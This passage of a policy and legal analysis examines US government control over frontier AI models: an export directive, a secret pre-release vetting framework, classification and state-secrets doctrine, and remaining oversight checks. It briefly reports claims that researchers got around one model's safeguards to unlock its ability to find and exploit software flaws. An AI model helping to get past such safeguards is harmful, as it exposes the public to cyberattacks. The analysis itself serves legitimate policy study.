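Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export licence for something it might otherwise do freely. The Commerce Department has often sent chip companies such letters about particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, but an order covering every foreigner was new.

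Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- Export regulations let it require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

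Both grounds are open to challenge. The department had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power. A risk from Chinese or Russian military intelligence does not obviously justify requiring a licence for a Canadian law firm.

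An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, but the directive lasted only 18 days, which gave the court little time to rule. The 2018 Act also exempts export controls from most of the usual rules for challenging agency decisions, so a plaintiff usually has to argue that the department had no authority or violated the Constitution.

The administration was concerned about hacking. An American company had told officials that researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use its full ability to find and exploit unknown flaws. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and also present in other models. Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert who also works for an AI security company, reviewed Amazon's analysis of the research and found no risks beyond those already posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. He said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity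 industry" saw a factual basis for the action. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not compare it with Stamos's assessment.

OpenAI went along with the restriction on GPT-5.6 Sol because it thought this was the quickest way to a wider release, but it said such a process should not become the long-term default. Sam Altman accepted the case for extensive safety testing but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers", according to a Reuters report in TechCentral.

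Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that the administration was deciding "company by company" who got the newest model, with "No law. No process. No oversight." An official who chooses the customers can reward allies and punish critics. No public evidence shows that anyone did so in June, but outsiders could not check because OpenAI had not named the 20 customers.

### The vetting rules now

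The administration finished its voluntary framework in August but decided not to publish it. The framework itself is not classified, though the tests and thresholds are, according to The Next Web. The public knows its contents mainly from leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports these provisions:

- It covers closed models that are state of the art and present a national security risk, without clearly defining either condition. It excludes open models.
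- Officials from several agencies review the model for up to 30 days before release.
- The developer keeps the model in a high-security environment during the review, limits its own employees' access and logs who uses it.

A company that never releases a finished model could avoid both the review and the limits on staff access, because the review period is counted back from a planned release. For a model that is released, the limits would begin just as months of internal use were ending, because officials asked for models as close to launch as possible.

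The preview probably gives the government only a small lead in general ability, since progress of 14 ECI points a year comes to 1.2 points in 30 days. A month could matter much more for hacking, where models have improved in jumps. The order allows for limits on how officials use a model during the review, but the framework is secret, so outsiders don't know whether the NSA could use one to attack a foreign network.

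Secrecy also favours large companies. Semafor reports worries that companies outside the briefings won't volunteer for a review they know little about (*White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, 2026). Nolan reports that smaller developers fear customers will prefer models the government has reviewed (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, 2026). In September, according to Stan, a coalition of left- and right-wing groups asked the White House to publish the framework (*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, 2026).

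The White House accord of September is voluntary, but it may do more about withheld models because its internal controls apply during training as well as deployment, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). At a meeting on 3 December, the companies that signed it agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a first board review of compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

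The public has lost its best source of government test results. CAISI, which published the comparison of Mythos Preview with released models, has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent director, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

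Two former officials told AP that the White House had asked CAISSI's staff to report to it informally. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move there. Supporters think this could bring the centre more money and influence. Critics worry that political staff could change or suppress its findings.

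### How secrecy blocks ordinary remedies

The 2009 executive order on classified information lets officials classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced for it. A company's own model is therefore not automatically secret, but an agency can classify its own test results, how it uses the model, and any version built for it. The order forbids classifying information to restrain competition or to hide a violation of law. A competitor would have trouble invoking that rule because it would first need to know what the agency had classified.

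In a recent case, the NSA and two other offices announced on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* reports that Anthropic had described a new theoretical attack days earlier, which it found with unreleased Claude models. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed that Cloudflare had been briefed on something important but could not give all the details.

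It is normal to keep an attack quiet until people can defend against it, and the agencies did warn the public. But people without a briefing have to trust the agencies, one of which does codebreaking, about how serious the problem is.

The government can invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of a case. The Supreme Court set the modern test in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). The widows of three civilians killed in a bomber crash wanted the Air Force's accident report. Under the test, the head of the department must make the claim personally, and the judge must decide whether there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would harm national security. The Court accepted the claim without reading the report. The report, made public decades later, described poor maintenance and revealed little about the secret equipment on board.

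The privilege can also make a contract unenforceable. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), two companies and the Navy blamed each other for the failure of a stealth aircraft project. The Court held that secrecy prevented a fair trial and left both sides where they had been before the suit. Secrecy might likewise prevent a developer from proving that an agency had broken a promise not to use its model for domestic surveillance.

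Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems that anyone, including a private company, supplies or uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a defence ministry lends such a system to the police to investigate ordinary crimes, the Act applies. The exclusion refers to systems, so the developer might still have duties for the underlying model, but regulators would have difficulty inspecting a model that runs only on a military network. California's SB 53 has no exclusion this broad, but it lets developers remove details from their public documents to protect national security.

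Public-records law doesn't help much either. The US Freedom of Information Act exempts classified records and companies' trade secrets, and an agency may refuse even to confirm that a record exists. The Act doesn't cover White House offices that only advise the President. If CAISSI's findings went to such an office, and no agency kept a copy, the public might not be able to request them until at least five years after the President left office.

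### The checks that remain

Several institutions can still act on a model that a government has reserved, but few of them could give it to anyone else:

| Check | Can it see the capability? | Can it limit the use? | Can it supply others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | Yes, though sometimes only a few members | Yes, by passing a law or refusing money | Only by passing a law |
| Inspectors general | Usually, in their own agency | No, they can only recommend | No |
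| Protected disclosures | Yes, if an insider comes forward | Indirectly | No |
| Courts | Only in a case that someone can bring | Yes, if the use is illegal | Rarely |
| The supplier | It knows the model but may not see the use | Yes, if its contract terms hold | Yes, unless a contract or the government forbids it |
| Rival states | Only through spying | Only by deterrence | Yes, with their own models |

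Congress has the most power. The Pentagon must notify the defence committees 30 days before it starts a special access program, its most secret type of program. For some of these programs, it may give the details only to each committee's chair and senior opposition member. An agency that only buys access to a model might not need a special access program, and the purchase could be hard to notice in the budget. Anthropic's $200 million contract, for example, was about 0.02% of a year's Pentagon spending.

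Work can continue even after Congress refuses to fund it. In 2003 Congress stopped funding Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search huge databases for signs of terrorism, but a classified annex let other agencies carry on parts of it. Members of the President's party may also not want to examine such work closely. Congress could soon become more willing to do so, since Democrats swept the November 2026 midterm elections, according to a headline in Fortune. In August, members of Congress had already begun asking why CAISSI no longer published its reports.

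Inspectors general investigate from inside an agency, often with access to classified files. The Defense Secretary can stop an investigation on national security grounds, although Congress must be told. In January 2025, Trump fired about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. A judge later ruled that the firings were illegal but did not reinstate them. The White House has no inspector general of its own, which is another reason it matters where CAISSI's staff report.

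Employees and contractors of intelligence agencies have a legal way to report classified information, unlike most of the private-sector whistleblowers discussed earlier. They can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence held back a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine, even though the inspector general had found it credible and urgent. The committees received it after its existence became public. A policy disagreement alone does not count as an urgent concern, so an employee could not use this process merely because they thought the public should have a model.

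Judges can read classified evidence in private, but someone has to bring a case first. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers and journalists who sued couldn't show that the government was likely to have intercepted their communications. People targeted with a secret model would have the same problem. Courts are much more useful against a measure that its targets know about, such as the June directive.

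A supplier can limit use through its contract, but it may be unable to enforce those limits. On a classified network, it may not see what officials ask the model to do, and it can't switch the model off if they have their own copy. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed that a supplier may lose government business by insisting on limits, and the Pentagon can look for another supplier that doesn't require them. Developers could better resist pressure to drop their limits if several insisted on the same terms, although an agreement to do so might raise antitrust problems.

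Rival states can end a government's exclusive access by building a comparable model, without anyone's permission. If a Chinese company built one and published its weights, hospitals and small software firms around the world could use it to defend themselves. But foreign competition does little to protect citizens from their own government. An official who wanted to use an American model against political opponents would not be deterred by the existence of a Chinese one, and might cite it as a reason for more secrecy.

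### Sharing access within government

In their paper on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose giving several independent groups access to the most capable systems. They also want governments to buy military AI from more than one developer, and they want both the executive and the legislature to employ people who understand the technology. Congressional staff with access to a model could check an agency's claims about what the model can do. Defence lawyers and judges' technical advisers could use the model to examine evidence the government had produced with it.

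Trahan is a co-sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight in a civilian-led federal framework. According to Nolan, she argues that oversight belongs where it "can be seen and questioned". A civilian agency would have less reason than the NSA to leave flaws unfixed. But CAISSI is part of a civilian department, and the White House still asked its staff to report to the NSA. A civilian agency would need protection for its leaders and budget, and a duty to publish.

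Several government agencies already make a similar decision together. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, they decide whether to tell a software company about a flaw or keep it secret for spying. Civilian departments such as Commerce and Treasury take part, so the intelligence agencies have to argue for keeping a flaw secret. But the NSA runs the secretariat, and every agency involved answers to the President. Sharing a model among agencies in this way would guard against one agency's narrow interests much better than against a president who wanted to misuse the model.

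Executive Order 14409 also directs officials to make it easier for state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. That would spread some of the benefit beyond the federal government. However, the order doesn't give any of them a right to access, and officials can change the list.

Giving branches of government their own copies of a model would increase the risk of theft. If each copy had a 2% chance of being stolen in a year, the hypothetical figure used earlier, having four copies instead of one would raise the chance of at least one theft from 2% to about 8%. The branches could instead share one closely guarded copy, but whoever ran the computers could watch the others' work or cut them off. The Constitution also limits how Congress could use a model. Congress can use one to investigate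 and write laws, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. If one party controls both the White House and Congress, the two branches might not check each other even if both have access.

Instead of the model itself, Congress could also ask for a log of who gave the model which tasks. The log would show whether officials had used the model against domestic opponents and, unlike the model, couldn't be used to attack computers. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, would be well suited to review it because the President can't dismiss the office's head. But the log would also list American intelligence operations, so the auditors would probably have to read it inside the agency and trust that it was complete.
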